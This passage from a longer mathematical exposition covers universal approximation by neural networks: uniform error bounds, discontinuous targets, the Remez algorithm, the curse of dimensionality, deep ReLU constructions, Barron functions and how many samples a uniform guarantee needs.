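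g(x) = 0.2 max(0, x) + 0.4 [max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.4) + max(0, x − 0.6) + max(0, x − 0.8)].

The segments never fall below the curve, so lowering the whole model by h²/8 halves its largest error. With a single segment, the lowered model is the line x − 1/8.

The proof doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. The square root of x has none on this interval, but the construction still works. The largest error is √h/4, on the first piece, so seven pieces bring the error below 0.1. We do need to know something about how quickly f can change to tell which h is small enough.

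The method also works with more input variables. We divide the cube into small triangles, tetrahedra or their higher-dimensional counterparts and interpolate linearly on each. The argument about weighted averages still holds. Bournez and colleagues cite a theorem that a ReLU network can compute any such continuous piecewise-linear function exactly, though the network may need more layers.

Whether a construction controls the largest error depends on its details. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) describes a network that detects which small box contains the input and returns a value stored for that box. This construction bounds only the average error. The detectors are continuous, so they cannot switch instantly at the walls between boxes, and the output can be far off in thin strips along the walls.

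### Targets that jump

If f jumps by J at some input, we can find two inputs, as close together as we like, where the values of f differ by as near to J as we like. A continuous model has almost the same value at both, so its two errors add up to almost J or more. Its largest error is therefore at least J/2.

Kripke and Holmes (1965), in *Approximation of Bounded Functions by Continuous Functions*, proved that this bound is exact. The oscillation of f at x is the limit of the spread of f's values over smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of x. If J is the largest oscillation of a bounded f, then some continuous model has a uniform error of J/2, and none has a smaller one. In a simple example from Maslyuchenko and Melnyk, the function that rounds every number down to an integer has jumps of 1, and the line x − 1/2 is within 1/2 of it everywhere.

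A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 jumps by 1 wherever the two classes touch, so no continuous model can stay within ε of it at every input if ε is below 1/2. The constant function 1/2 has a worst-case error of 1/2, the smallest any continuous model can achieve.

The average error can approach zero even when the largest error does not. Sutherland takes a target that is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, and replaces the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = s. As s shrinks to zero, the average error goes to zero under every fixed distribution of inputs. The largest error stays at 1, because just to the right of zero the target is 1 and the ramp is still close to 0. Centring the ramp on the jump reduces the largest error to 1/2, and no continuous function can reduce it further.

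With more than two classes, the best error can exceed J/2. In *Distance to Spaces of Continuous Functions*, Cascales, Marciszewski and Raja prove only that the best error for functions with several outputs lies between J/2 and J. Suppose three classes meet at one input, with target outputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two of these are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart in Euclidean distance, so J/2 is about 0.71. The model has a single output at the meeting point, and the output that minimizes the largest distance to the three targets is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is about 0.82 from each.

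The barrier disappears if X leaves a gap between the classes. Let V and W be compact sets with no point in common, where the label is 1 on V and 0 on W. Write dist(x, V) for the distance from x to the nearest point of V. The function

dist(x, W) / (dist(x, V) + dist(x, W))

is continuous, equals 1 on V and equals 0 on W, so the universal approximation theorem applies to it. The model has to be steep if the gap is narrow. To stay within ε of both labels, it must change by at least 1 − 2ε across a gap of width r, and its Lipschitz constant is then at least (1 − 2ε)/r. For ε = 0.1 and r = 0.02, that is 40.

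Rounding the model's output to 0 or 1 also gets around the barrier, because the rounded model can jump too. But each error is then either 0 or 1, so the rounded model satisfies a tolerance below 1 only if its boundary is in exactly the right place. If the boundary is off by even a millionth, some inputs have an error of 1.

If no jump in the target exceeds 2ε, Kripke and Holmes's theorem gives a continuous function within ε of it. If every jump is strictly smaller than 2ε and X is compact, some continuous function is closer than ε, which leaves room for the error of a network that approximates it. For example, x² rounded to the nearest 0.1 has ten jumps of 0.1 between 0 and 1. The unrounded x² is within 0.05 of it, and the five-unit network is within 0.06.

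### Input spaces that are unbounded or not closed

A ReLU network with one input has finitely many kinks, so it is a straight line beyond the last one. Its error for x² is therefore unbounded over the real line. Its error for sin x is also unbounded if the final line has any slope. If that line is flat, the worst-case error is at least 1, because no constant is less than 1 away from both 1 and −1. The constant model g(x) = 0 has a worst-case error of 1, so no ReLU network can do better on sin x.

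*Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) calls it a common misconception that networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on an unbounded space. They can't uniformly approximate sin x or eˣ unless the activation is tailored to those functions. Many theorems about unbounded spaces guarantee a small error only on each bounded part, and van Nuland notes that they allow the error to grow exponentially as the inputs get larger.

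Neural networks can approximate some functions over the whole space, including every continuous function that tends to zero far from the origin, such as a bell curve. Van Nuland proves that one hidden layer is enough for these functions if the activation is continuous and nonlinear and approaches a straight line at each end, as ReLU does.

This is surprising when there are two or more inputs, because a single unit has the same value all along a line and so does not fade with distance. No nonzero network with one hidden layer fades with distance either. The proof for two inputs averages N ridges that pass through the origin at evenly spaced angles. Each ridge is a bump across one direction and constant along the other. All the ridges overlap at the origin, but only about 1/R of them pass over a given point at a large distance R, so the average falls off like 1/R. As N grows, these averages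 converge uniformly to a function that vanishes at infinity.

Depth also matters more on an unbounded space. One hidden layer is always enough on a compact set, but van Nuland constructs networks with two hidden layers that no network with one can approximate on the whole space, given two or more inputs and a sigmoid activation. For any distance D, there is a two-layer network such that every one-layer network, however wide, differs from it by more than D at some input.

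A compact set must also be closed, and this matters even for bounded functions. The function sin(1/x) is continuous for 0 < x ≤ 1, but it keeps reaching both 1 and −1 as x approaches zero. A network is continuous at zero, so its output approaches a single value there, and its error is at least 1. Giving the target a value at zero would close the input space, but the target would then have an oscillation of 2 at that point, so J/2 would give the same bound.

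### Deciding whether a fixed class is good enough

Some polynomial of degree at most n is within epsilon of a continuous function f everywhere on a closed, bounded interval exactly when the smallest uniform error such polynomials can achieve is at most epsilon. Chebyshev's equioscillation theorem characterizes the polynomial that achieves this smallest error. A polynomial p of degree at most n does so if and only if there are n + 2 inputs, in increasing order, at which f − p equals plus or minus its maximum absolute value, with the sign changing from each input to the next.

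Lines have n = 1, so three inputs are enough. The error of x − 1/8 as a model of x² alternates in this way at 0, 1/2 and 1, so no line does better. To prove this directly, suppose some line q had a largest error below 1/8. At 0 and 1, where the curve is 1/8 above x − 1/8, q would have to be higher than x − 1/8. At 1/2, where the curve is 1/8 below x − 1/8, q would have to be lower. The difference between q and x − 1/8 would then change sign twice, but the difference between two lines is a line and can change sign at most once. So every line has a largest error of at least 1/8, and none meets ε = 0.1.

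The same argument gives a lower bound even from a poor polynomial. If the error of a polynomial of degree at most n alternates in sign at n + 2 inputs, then no polynomial of that degree has a uniform error below the smallest of these errors in absolute value. For the line x − 1/6, the errors at 0, 1/2 and 1 alternate in sign, and the smallest is 1/12 in absolute value. Checking this one line at three inputs is therefore enough to rule out ε = 0.08 for every line.

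The Remez algorithm, which Evgeny Remez published in 1934, turns this into a procedure:

1. Choose n + 2 inputs in the interval.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most n whose errors at these inputs are E, −E, E and so on. This means solving n + 2 linear equations for the n + 1 coefficients and E. By the lower bound above, no polynomial of degree n has a uniform error below |E|.
3. Find the largest error M of p over the whole interval. The smallest possible uniform error is now known to lie between |E| and M.
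4. If |E| and M are close enough, stop. Otherwise, exchange the inputs for new ones where the error of p is at its peaks, keeping the signs alternating and including the largest peak, and return to step 2.

For eˣ between 0 and 1 and a straight line, we can start with the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Round | Inputs | Lower bound \|E\| | Largest error M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.1052 | 0.1067 |
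| 2 | 0, 0.5413, 1 | 0.1059 | 0.1059 |

The second round gives the best line, about 0.894 + 1.718x. If we only want to know whether some line meets a given tolerance, one round is often enough. The first round shows that no line meets ε = 0.10, because 0.1052 is larger, and that the line it finds meets ε = 0.15. Only a tolerance between 0.1052 and 0.1067 would need the second round. Allowing a quadratic reduces the smallest uniform error to about 0.009.

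Counting sign changes can also rule out some networks. The five-piece model of x², lowered by h²/8, has an error of 0.005 that alternates in sign at 11 inputs: the six knots and the five midpoints. A continuous model with five linear pieces and a smaller maximum error would have to cross this model ten times. Each model has at most four kinks, so their difference has at most nine linear pieces and can change sign at most nine times. So no continuous model with five linear pieces is within 0.004 of x² at every input. This includes every network with one hidden layer of four ReLU units, because such a network has at most four kinks.

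Deep networks can have far more kinks, so the number of alternations this method needs for a proof quickly becomes too large. The method also doesn't carry over directly to functions of several inputs, because the points have no natural order along which the signs could alternate.

A best network of a given size may not exist. With a smooth sigmoid σ, the two-unit network (σ(x + h) − σ(x))/h matches the derivative of σ to within any positive tolerance if h is small enough. For the usual logistic sigmoid, no two-unit network equals that derivative, so none is best. The weights 1/h grow without limit as the error goes to zero.

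### How constructive the proofs are

Cybenko's original proof shows that a close enough network exists, but doesn't construct one or specify its weights. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, it relies on two theorems of functional analysis, the Hahn–Banach theorem and the Riesz representation theorem. If networks could not get arbitrarily close to some continuous function, these theorems would provide a nonzero way of assigning positive and negative weight to regions of X under which the weighted integral of every unit is zero. Making sigmoid units steeper and steeper then shows that every half-space would have total weight zero. Only the zero weighting has that property, which contradicts the weighting being nonzero.

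Sutherland gives another indirect proof, based on a generalisation of Weierstrass's result called the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The theorem is that a family of continuous functions on a compact set is dense if it meets three conditions: sums, constant multiples and products of members are also members; at each input, some member is nonzero; and for any two different inputs, some member takes different values. Networks with an exponential activation qualify, because the product of two exponentials is another exponential. The last step is to replace each exponential with a close enough sum of sigmoid units.

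Recent work gives more explicit constructions. In *Geometric separation and constructive universal approximation with two hidden layers*, Sung (2026) first constructs networks that separate disjoint regions, then uses them to build a network for any continuous target on any compact set. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* shows how to translate an arithmetic circuit that computes the target into a network, with explicit limits on the network's depth and width. This is useful when we already have an algorithm for the target and want a network that does the same thing.

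Bournez and colleagues construct one fixed ReLU network, at most 12 units wide, for all continuous target functions f on the cube [0,1]^d. Its inputs are x, a number whose digits describe f, and the tolerance ε. We feed the network's output back into it repeatedly, and after enough rounds the result is meant to be within ε of f(x).

The network simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a string of symbols. The hard part is converting x into such a string. The first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, and a ReLU network cannot compute a jump, so any conversion into digits has to fail for some inputs. Bournez and colleagues therefore run two conversions, one of x and one of x shifted by ε/2, designed so that at least one always succeeds. Each conversion also produces an error signal that is zero if it succeeded. The network doubles this signal repeatedly, subtracts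 it from the corresponding answer, and returns the larger of the two results. The doubling eventually pushes a wrong answer below zero, so the network returns the other one.

If the error signal is positive but extremely small, this can take arbitrarily long, as Bournez and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a polynomial bound on the number of rounds for dyadic inputs, which have finitely many binary digits. They state in their theorem that one number of rounds works for every real x, but their proof does not provide such a number. Although the network is universal, someone still has to supply the description of f, which takes as much knowledge of the target as any other construction.

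None of these constructions resembles ordinary training. According to *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025), existing theory that combines approximation guarantees with explicit training procedures is preliminary and mostly limited to shallow networks and simple targets.

### What existence theorems leave open

Knowing that a network exists does not help much if we cannot find it. Sutherland points out that some network closely approximates the next bit in a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and that a huge decision tree can do the same. Finding the weights that best fit a data set is NP-hard in general, even for a single ReLU unit with squared error, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Universal families are also too rich for PAC learning of binary labels, because for any finite set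 of distinct inputs and any labels, some member reproduces those labels exactly.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper on AI, accepts that networks can represent the functions in question. It argues that the theorem doesn't show that the right function can be learned, or even specified, when modelling a complex system. This reading of the theorem is correct, and the difficulty of specifying the function applies directly to a uniform tolerance. But the theorem also gives no reason to think that learning will fail.

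The classical theorems also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conditions for existence are different in floating-point arithmetic. For most common activations, some floating-point network equals the rounded target exactly at every floating-point input in [−1,1]^d.

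The target need not be continuous, because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, with a gap between each and the next. Even the identity activation σ(t) = t works. In exact arithmetic, a network with this activation can produce only straight lines and planes, but the construction uses the slight nonlinearity that rounding errors introduce into floating-point addition and multiplication.

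Hwang and colleagues assumed that the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds each activation correctly. Real hardware often does neither. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to any order of addition and to activations with small errors. They also found that floating-point networks can be universal only if, for any two different inputs, some possible first-layer unit gives different outputs. If none does, later layers receive the same numbers for both inputs, so the network gives the same output for both. A correctly rounded cosine fails this condition in several number formats, even though the cosine meets the conditions of the classical theorem because it is continuous and not a polynomial.

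For the floating-point networks of Hwang and colleagues, a simple method that tracks ranges of values through the layers also gives the exact range of outputs over any box of inputs. There is therefore no limit on what provably robust networks can represent. In practice, they are much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Hwang and colleagues report over 99% accuracy for the best ordinary networks and less than 63% for the best provably robust ones. Better provably robust networks are possible, by the existence theorem, but they may be too large to run or too hard to find.

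The universal approximation theorem also does not specify m, the number of units. As Zhao stresses, m can depend on both the target f and ε, so the theorem does not guarantee that one fixed m works for all targets.

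## How large the model has to be

If we know only a Lipschitz constant for the target, we can calculate how many numbers the model has to store. The count is manageable with two or three input variables but far too large with fifty.

### Counting cells

Let the target have Lipschitz constant K on the unit cube [0,1]^d, where we measure distance in the max-norm. Divide the cube into cells with sides of 2ε/K. Every point of a cell is within ε/K of the cell's centre, so the target at that point is within ε of its value at the centre. A model that returns the central value throughout each cell therefore meets the tolerance. It stores one number per cell, and the number of cells is about

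(K/2ε)^d.

With K = 1 and ε = 0.05 this is 10^d, which means ten numbers for one input, a hundred for two, and ten billion for ten. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need 10^784. Richard Bellman called this exponential growth with the number of inputs the curse of dimensionality. Halving ε multiplies the count by 2^d.

Any kind of model must store this much information. A target function can have a pyramid-shaped bump on each cell, starting from 0 at the walls and either rising to 0.05 or falling to -0.05 at the centre. Each of the 10^d bumps can point either way, which gives 2^(10^d) possible targets, all with Lipschitz constant 1. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so no single model can approximate both to a tolerance below 0.05. At such a tolerance, each target therefore needs its own model, and it takes at least 10^d bits to specify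 which one.

### What smoothness buys

A smoother target allows larger cells. Suppose all its partial derivatives of order s are at most 1 in absolute value. We can then store a Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell instead of a single value. If the cell has sides of length 2r, the polynomial's error is at most (dr)^s/s!. The cells can therefore have sides proportional to ε^(1/s), so their number grows as ε^(−d/s) instead of ε^(−d).

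For ten inputs and ε = 0.01, the bound gives these sizes:

| Smoothness s | Cells | Coefficients per cell | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500¹⁰ | 1 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 36¹⁰ | 11 | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 5¹⁰ | 1,001 | 9.8 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 2¹⁰ | 92,378 | 9.5 × 10⁷ |

Going from s = 1 to s = 10 reduces the count by a factor of about 10¹⁹. But the rate leaves out constants that depend on d and s, and these can be enormous. In the last row, where s = d = 10, the rate ε^(−d/s) is 1/ε, or 100, while the actual count is almost a million times larger.

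In one variable, the number of coefficients in a single polynomial over the whole interval grows with the same exponent as the number of cells. *SUPN* (Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues, 2025) states Dunham Jackson's classical theorem. Suppose the k-th derivative of the target changes by at most a constant times r^α between inputs a distance r apart, with α between 0 and 1. Then for every n some polynomial of degree n has a uniform error of at most a constant times n^(−(k+α)). The number of coefficients needed for error ε therefore grows as ε^(−1/s), where s = k + α.

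### Building x² from a sawtooth

ReLU networks produce only flat pieces, so it isn't obvious that they can exploit smoothness at all. To use Taylor polynomials they have to multiply, and since

xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²),

it is enough to be able to square. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, found a very economical way to do that.

The construction starts from the piecewise linear interpolation of x² between 0 and 1, using equal pieces of length h. Its error is h²/4 at the midpoint of each piece, so halving the pieces lowers the interpolation by h²/4 at each old midpoint. The second derivative of x² is constant, so the correction is the same triangle on every piece, and one sawtooth function can make all the corrections.

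Depth makes the sawtooth cheap. Let t(x) be a single tooth, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0:

t(x) = 2x for x < 1/2, and 2(1 − x) for x ≥ 1/2.

Three ReLU units compute it. Applying t to its own output gives two teeth, and applying it m times gives a function t_m with 2^(m−1) teeth. The model

g_m(x) = x − t₁(x)/4 − t₂(x)/16 − … − t_m(x)/4^m

is the interpolation of x² with 2^m pieces, and its error is (2^(−m))²/4 = 2^(−2m−2). At x = 1/4, for example, x² is 1/16. The first tooth gives 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and the second subtracts another 1/16, which makes the model exact there.

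With m = 9 the error is 2^(−20), just under 10⁻⁶, and the nine teeth take 27 ReLU units. A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for every kink, so the same interpolation method needs 500 pieces and 500 units to reach an error of 10⁻⁶. Lowering the segments by half their error reduces that to 354 pieces, but the sign-change argument for piecewise-linear models shows that any network with one hidden layer needs at least 353 units. Each further decimal digit of accuracy adds one or two teeth to the deep network and multiplies the size of the shallow one by about three.

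Yarotsky combines these squaring networks into multipliers and uses them to build local Taylor polynomials. The resulting ReLU architecture can approximate any target of smoothness s to within ε with on the order of ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) weights and a depth of order ln(1/ε). For very smooth targets, depth has to grow to keep the network this small. He also proves that a fixed-depth network needs a number of units that grows as a power of 1/ε for any twice continuously differentiable target that is not a straight line or plane, whereas a deep network for x² needs only a multiple of ln(1/ε). For a general target, the factor ε^(−d/s) remains, so the number of weights still grows exponentially with the input dimension d, which is the curse of dimensionality.

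### The lower bound and its condition

The numbers stored in the table of cells are values of the target, so they depend continuously on it. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that if a method's n parameters depend continuously on the target, and the method approximates every target of smoothness s to within ε, then n is at least a constant times ε^(−d/s). No such method can therefore have a better exponent than the table. As Yarotsky explains, the bound assumes nothing about how the model depends on its parameters, so it applies to networks of any depth.

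For Lipschitz targets, the bumps give a short proof. Let their heights be positive or negative, with the largest absolute value equal to 0.05. With m cells, the lists of heights form the surface of an m-dimensional cube. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from this surface to fewer than m numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So if a model has fewer than m parameters and they depend continuously on the target, some target f and its negative −f are given the same model. These two targets differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so the model is off by at least 0.05 for one of them. Any tolerance below 0.05 therefore requires at least 10^d parameters, and the table of cells achieves an error of 0.05 with exactly 10^d.

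Without some condition, counting parameters would be pointless, because one parameter would be enough for any continuous target and any ε. We could list all polynomials with rational coefficients and use each polynomial's place in the list as its parameter. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) calls such unrestricted methods unreasonable, and *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) attributes the continuity condition to the need for numerical stability. The manifold width, which *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (2024) studies, uses a common but stricter version of the condition above that also requires the model to depend continuously on its parameters.

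### Packing digits into weights

Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, drops the condition and needs only about the square root of the number of weights. For a Lipschitz target, the uniform error of his networks with W weights falls as W^(−2/d), compared with W^(−1/d) for interpolation. The construction has four steps:

1. Interpolate the target on a coarse grid with about W knots.
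2. Lay a finer grid over the cube and round the remaining error at each fine knot to a multiple of a fixed step. The step is large enough that neighbouring values differ by −1, 0 or 1 steps.
3. Store all these differences for one patch of the cube as the base-3 digits of a single weight.
4. Use successive layers to extract the digits, each time multiplying by 3 and splitting off the whole part, and add the correction they describe to the coarse interpolation.

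No ReLU architecture can make the error shrink faster than W^(−2/d) for all continuous targets, where W is the number of weights and d is the input dimension. At that rate, the number of weights needed to reach error ε grows as ε^(−d/2), which is still exponential in d.

The number of bits does not fall, because each of the W weights carries about W digits. That makes about W² digits in total, which is the size of the old table. Ignoring constants, ten billion stored values become 100,000 weights with 100,000 base-3 digits each. A standard double-precision number holds about 33 base-3 digits.

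The networks are also fragile. A slight change in the target can move a value across a rounding threshold and change the digits stored in a weight, and changing a leading digit alters the weight substantially. An error in a weight triples each time the network extracts a digit. Splitting off the whole part of a number is a discontinuous operation, so a ReLU network has to approximate each jump with a steep ramp. For 100 digits, the slope has to exceed 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. To reach the best rate, the number of layers must also grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, whereas interpolation works at a fixed depth.

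In exact arithmetic, the finished network is still within ε everywhere. Yarotsky acknowledges that approximation with discontinuous parameters has a reputation for being unreliable, but defends these networks by noting that they resemble residual networks, which have dozens or hundreds of layers and recognise images very accurately. However, the resemblance is in how the layers are arranged, and ordinary number formats cannot store the digits that produce the faster rate.

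Requiring continuity may not be strict enough either. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) reports the criticism that a continuous map can still be too unstable to compute with. One remedy is to require a Lipschitz map, so that the parameters change at most in proportion to the change in the target. Even then, finding the best parameters may be NP-hard, according to *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks*.

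### Barron functions

Some classes of targets escape exponential growth in d. The best known goes back to Andrew Barron's work in the early 1990s and describes a target by the waves that make it up:

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ξ) e^(2πi ξ·x) dξ,

where |f̂(ξ)| is the strength of the wave with frequency vector ξ. The Barron norm of order s gives more weight to faster waves:

‖f‖_s = ∫ (1 + |ξ₁| + … + |ξ_d|)^s |f̂(ξ)| dξ.

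Only the values of f on the cube matter, so we define its norm as the smallest value of this integral over all extensions of f to the whole space. A Barron function is one whose norm is finite.

Such functions are easy to approximate because we can rewrite the integral as the average of a random function that a few units can compute. Drawing N samples of this function and averaging them gives a network whose typical error at any fixed input is proportional to ‖f‖_s/√N, with no separate dependence on the dimension. The same bound holds when the squared error is averaged over inputs, so at least one choice of the N samples gives a network with an L2 error of that order.

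The uniform norm is harder, because one draw has to work at every input. It is enough to control the error on a fine grid, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d. The chance of a large error at any one point falls off exponentially with the square of the error, so requiring the error bound to hold at every grid point increases it only by the square root of the logarithm of the number of points, a factor of about √(d ln N).

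Barron proved a uniform rate of N^(−1/2) in 1992 for functions with a finite norm of order 1, using units that jump from 0 to 1. Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender obtained the same rate for ReLU networks in 2023, with a factor of √d in front. Liao, Ming and Yu (2025), in *Sharp Uniform Approximation for Spectral Barron Functions by Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required order to 1/2 at the price of a logarithmic factor. For a network with L hidden layers of N ReLU units each, and 0 < sL ≤ 1/2, they prove that some choice of weights gives

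uniform error ≤ 45 ‖f‖_s N^(−sL) √(1 + dL ln N),

and that some choice gives

L2 error ≤ 13√2 ‖f‖_s N^(−sL).

The table shows how many units these bounds require for one hidden layer with ε = 0.05, ‖f‖_s = 1 and s = 1/2. The cell count is for a target known only to have Lipschitz constant 1.

| Inputs d | Cells | Units for an L2 error of 0.05 | Units for a uniform error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
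| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 135,000 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 135,000 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 135,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ |

These sizes are sufficient, but much smaller networks may also work. With ten inputs, the uniform guarantee requires about a thousand times as many units as the L2 guarantee, and with a thousand inputs the ratio is larger. But the number of units it requires grows only a little faster than the number of inputs, d, while the number of cells grows exponentially in d.

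Liao and colleagues also show that the exponent cannot be improved. For every L and N, they construct a wave that oscillates too fast for any network of that size to approximate well. The wave's Barron norm is little more than 2. Every such network has an error of at least about 0.056 N^(−sL), even when the error is averaged over the cube. This lower bound has no factor of √(d ln N), so it doesn't show whether a uniform guarantee requires a larger network than an average one.

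The required number of units can still depend on the dimension through the norm. A wave that oscillates n times along one coordinate has an order-1/2 norm of about √n, and the number of units grows roughly as the square of the norm. A function of many inputs can contain strong, fast waves in far more ways. Smoothness alone would need s = d/2 to match the rate ε^(−2), which for 100 inputs means bounded derivatives up to order 50. Barron functions need not be this smooth, and Liao and colleagues give quite rough examples. But using the bound requires knowing something about the target's Fourier transform, and the target is usually known only through data.

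### Targets with a short recipe

Many target functions are built from simple steps, and the number of steps may affect model size more than smoothness does. Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and combines the last two. Suppose also that each of these seven two-input functions has Lipschitz constant 1 in the max-norm, with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. An error at one level passes to the next without growing, so errors of at most 0.05/3 at each of the three levels add up to at most 0.05. Each function then needs 30² = 900 cells, so the whole model needs 6,300, compared with 10⁸ for a single grid over all eight inputs. With 1,024 inputs and ten levels, the total is about ten million instead of 10¹⁰²⁴.

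*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* measures a target function's difficulty by the size of a circuit that computes it. The circuit's gates are elementary operations such as addition, multiplication, roots and maxima. Translating the circuit into a network at most doubles the error, and the network's size depends on the circuit's size, depth and types of gate.

One of its examples compares the square root of x with a typical path of Brownian motion, the random motion of a particle in a fluid. By the usual measure, the two are about equally rough, because each can change by about √r over a short distance r. A bound based only on this roughness gives the same network size for both, of order ε^(−2). The circuit bound for the square root is smaller, of order ε^(−1).

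Approximating the square root on [0, 1] to within ε = 0.001 takes 62,500 linear pieces if the knots are equally spaced, because the piece next to zero has to be tiny and all the others must be the same width. Placing the knots at (i/n)⁴ for i from 0 to n keeps the largest error below 1/(2n²), so 23 pieces are enough. The square root is rough only at zero, so we know where to put the short pieces. A Brownian path is rough everywhere, so no part of it can be covered with widely spaced knots.

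The gap is much larger for shortest paths. Take a network of k towns, with the length of the direct road between each pair as input and the shortest distance between each pair as output. With ten towns there are 45 inputs, and even for K = 1 the cell count at ε = 0.05 is 10⁴⁵. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves the problem by allowing one more town as a stopover at each stage and keeping the shorter of the old and new routes. It takes about k³ steps, each an addition and a minimum. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* derives a network whose size grows only as log(1/ε) for a fixed number of towns, against ε^(−ck²) from the Lipschitz property alone, where c is a positive constant. For ReLU networks the dependence on ε disappears, since

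min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

is exact, and a few thousand units are enough for ten towns.

### Are real targets worst cases?

The lower bounds over a class show that any given architecture fails on some function in the class, but that function may resemble a random field of bumps and be nothing like a practical target. The shortest-path example supports this objection. Yarotsky proves that for every d and s, some individual functions require networks whose size grows at least as fast as ε^(−d/(9s)) along some sequence of tolerances tending to zero, even if we tailor the architecture to the function. But he gives no reason to expect such functions in applications.

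A small model can be within ε of the target even when the input dimension d is large. Proving this for a particular model requires stating which structure the target has, such as a Barron norm below a given number, a known way of combining low-dimensional parts, or a circuit of a given size. The claim that real targets are not worst cases is too vague to use in a proof. If the target lacks the assumed structure, the bound on the model's size no longer applies.

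Good average performance is not enough to establish the structure either, as KataGo's losses to ring attacks show.

If we have an explicit algorithm for the function, we can run it directly, and a network is mainly useful for speed or for fitting into a larger system. The circuit bounds are more useful when we know only how the number of steps grows with the accuracy, not the steps themselves. We can then use the bounds to decide how large a network to allow, though finding its weights from samples is a separate problem.

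## How many samples it takes to learn one

Even if some small network is within ε of the target at every input, we still have to find its weights, often knowing only the target's values at a limited number of inputs. These samples can bound the error at other inputs only if we also assume something about the target, and the number of samples we need depends mostly on that assumption.

### Why samples alone are not enough

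Call any procedure that turns samples into a model a learner. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner receives the target's values at m inputs and no other information about the target.
2. The input space X contains at least one other input, x₀.
3. For any number v, some possible target has the sampled values at the m inputs and the value v at x₀.
4. The model depends only on what the learner receives.

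The learner therefore returns the same model g for every target described in premise 3. Since g(x₀) is a single number and v can be any number, for any bound B some possible target has |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| > B.

Suppose we sample x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function x² + c sin(10πx) has the same eleven values for every c. With c = 1,000, it differs from x² by 1,000 at x = 0.05. This function has derivatives of every order, so assuming that the target is smooth doesn't help unless we also specify how smooth. Holding back some samples for testing doesn't help either, because the test would still check the function only at sampled points.

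Premise 2 fails if X is finite and we can sample all of it. This is possible for a function of two bytes, which has 65,536 possible inputs, but not for a function of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, which has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. In most cases we have to give up premise 3 and assume that the target belongs to some restricted set, called the target class.

*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes the best model a learner can choose from its samples. The samples narrow the target class to the functions that fit them. The best model is at the centre of this smaller set, where the largest distance to any function in the set is as small as possible. That distance is the smallest error anyone can guarantee from those samples. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) points out that this method is difficult to carry out in practice.

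### A bound from samples and Lipschitz constants

Suppose that f and g have Lipschitz constants K_f and K_g, and that every input in X is within a distance r of some sample. Since the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_f + K_g, it can exceed the error at the nearest sample by at most (K_f + K_g) r, and so

uniform error ≤ largest error at the samples + (K_f + K_g) r.

For x² and the line x − 1/8, the constants are 2 and 1. With 61 evenly spaced samples from 0 to 1, r is 1/120 and the largest error at the samples is 0.125. The bound is 0.125 + 3/120 = 0.15, so these samples prove that the line is within 0.15 of the target everywhere.

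We can measure the errors at the samples, work out r from their positions, and find at least an upper limit for K_g from the model. But K_f is an assumption about the target. If two sampled values differ by more than K_f times the distance between their inputs, the proposed K_f is too small, but samples can't show that it is large enough. The eleven samples of x² + 1,000 sin(10πx) are consistent with K_f = 2, although the function's slope exceeds 31,000 in places.

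Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, use the same inequality for gradients. They fit a network to a computationally intensive simulation and use the network to suggest better designs. They present the inequality as a way to understand errors, not as a certificate. The constants for a trained network are rarely available in closed form, and verifying r beyond a few dimensions takes a lot of computation.

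For targets on the unit cube with Lipschitz constant K in the max-norm, (K/2ε)^d samples are enough, one at the centre of each cell in the earlier cell count. No method can guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere with fewer. With m samples, where m is smaller than this, the cubes with sides 2ε/K around the samples have a total volume below 1, so some input x₀ is more than ε/K from every sample. A pyramid of slope K centred at x₀ can rise above ε and still be zero at every sample. The learner returns the same model whether the target is this pyramid or its negative, and for at least one of them the model is off by more than ε at x₀.

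In the earlier example with ten inputs, this means ten billion samples, one per cell. If we draw the samples at random, we need about 230 billion to land in every cell.

### Small networks can hide narrow bumps

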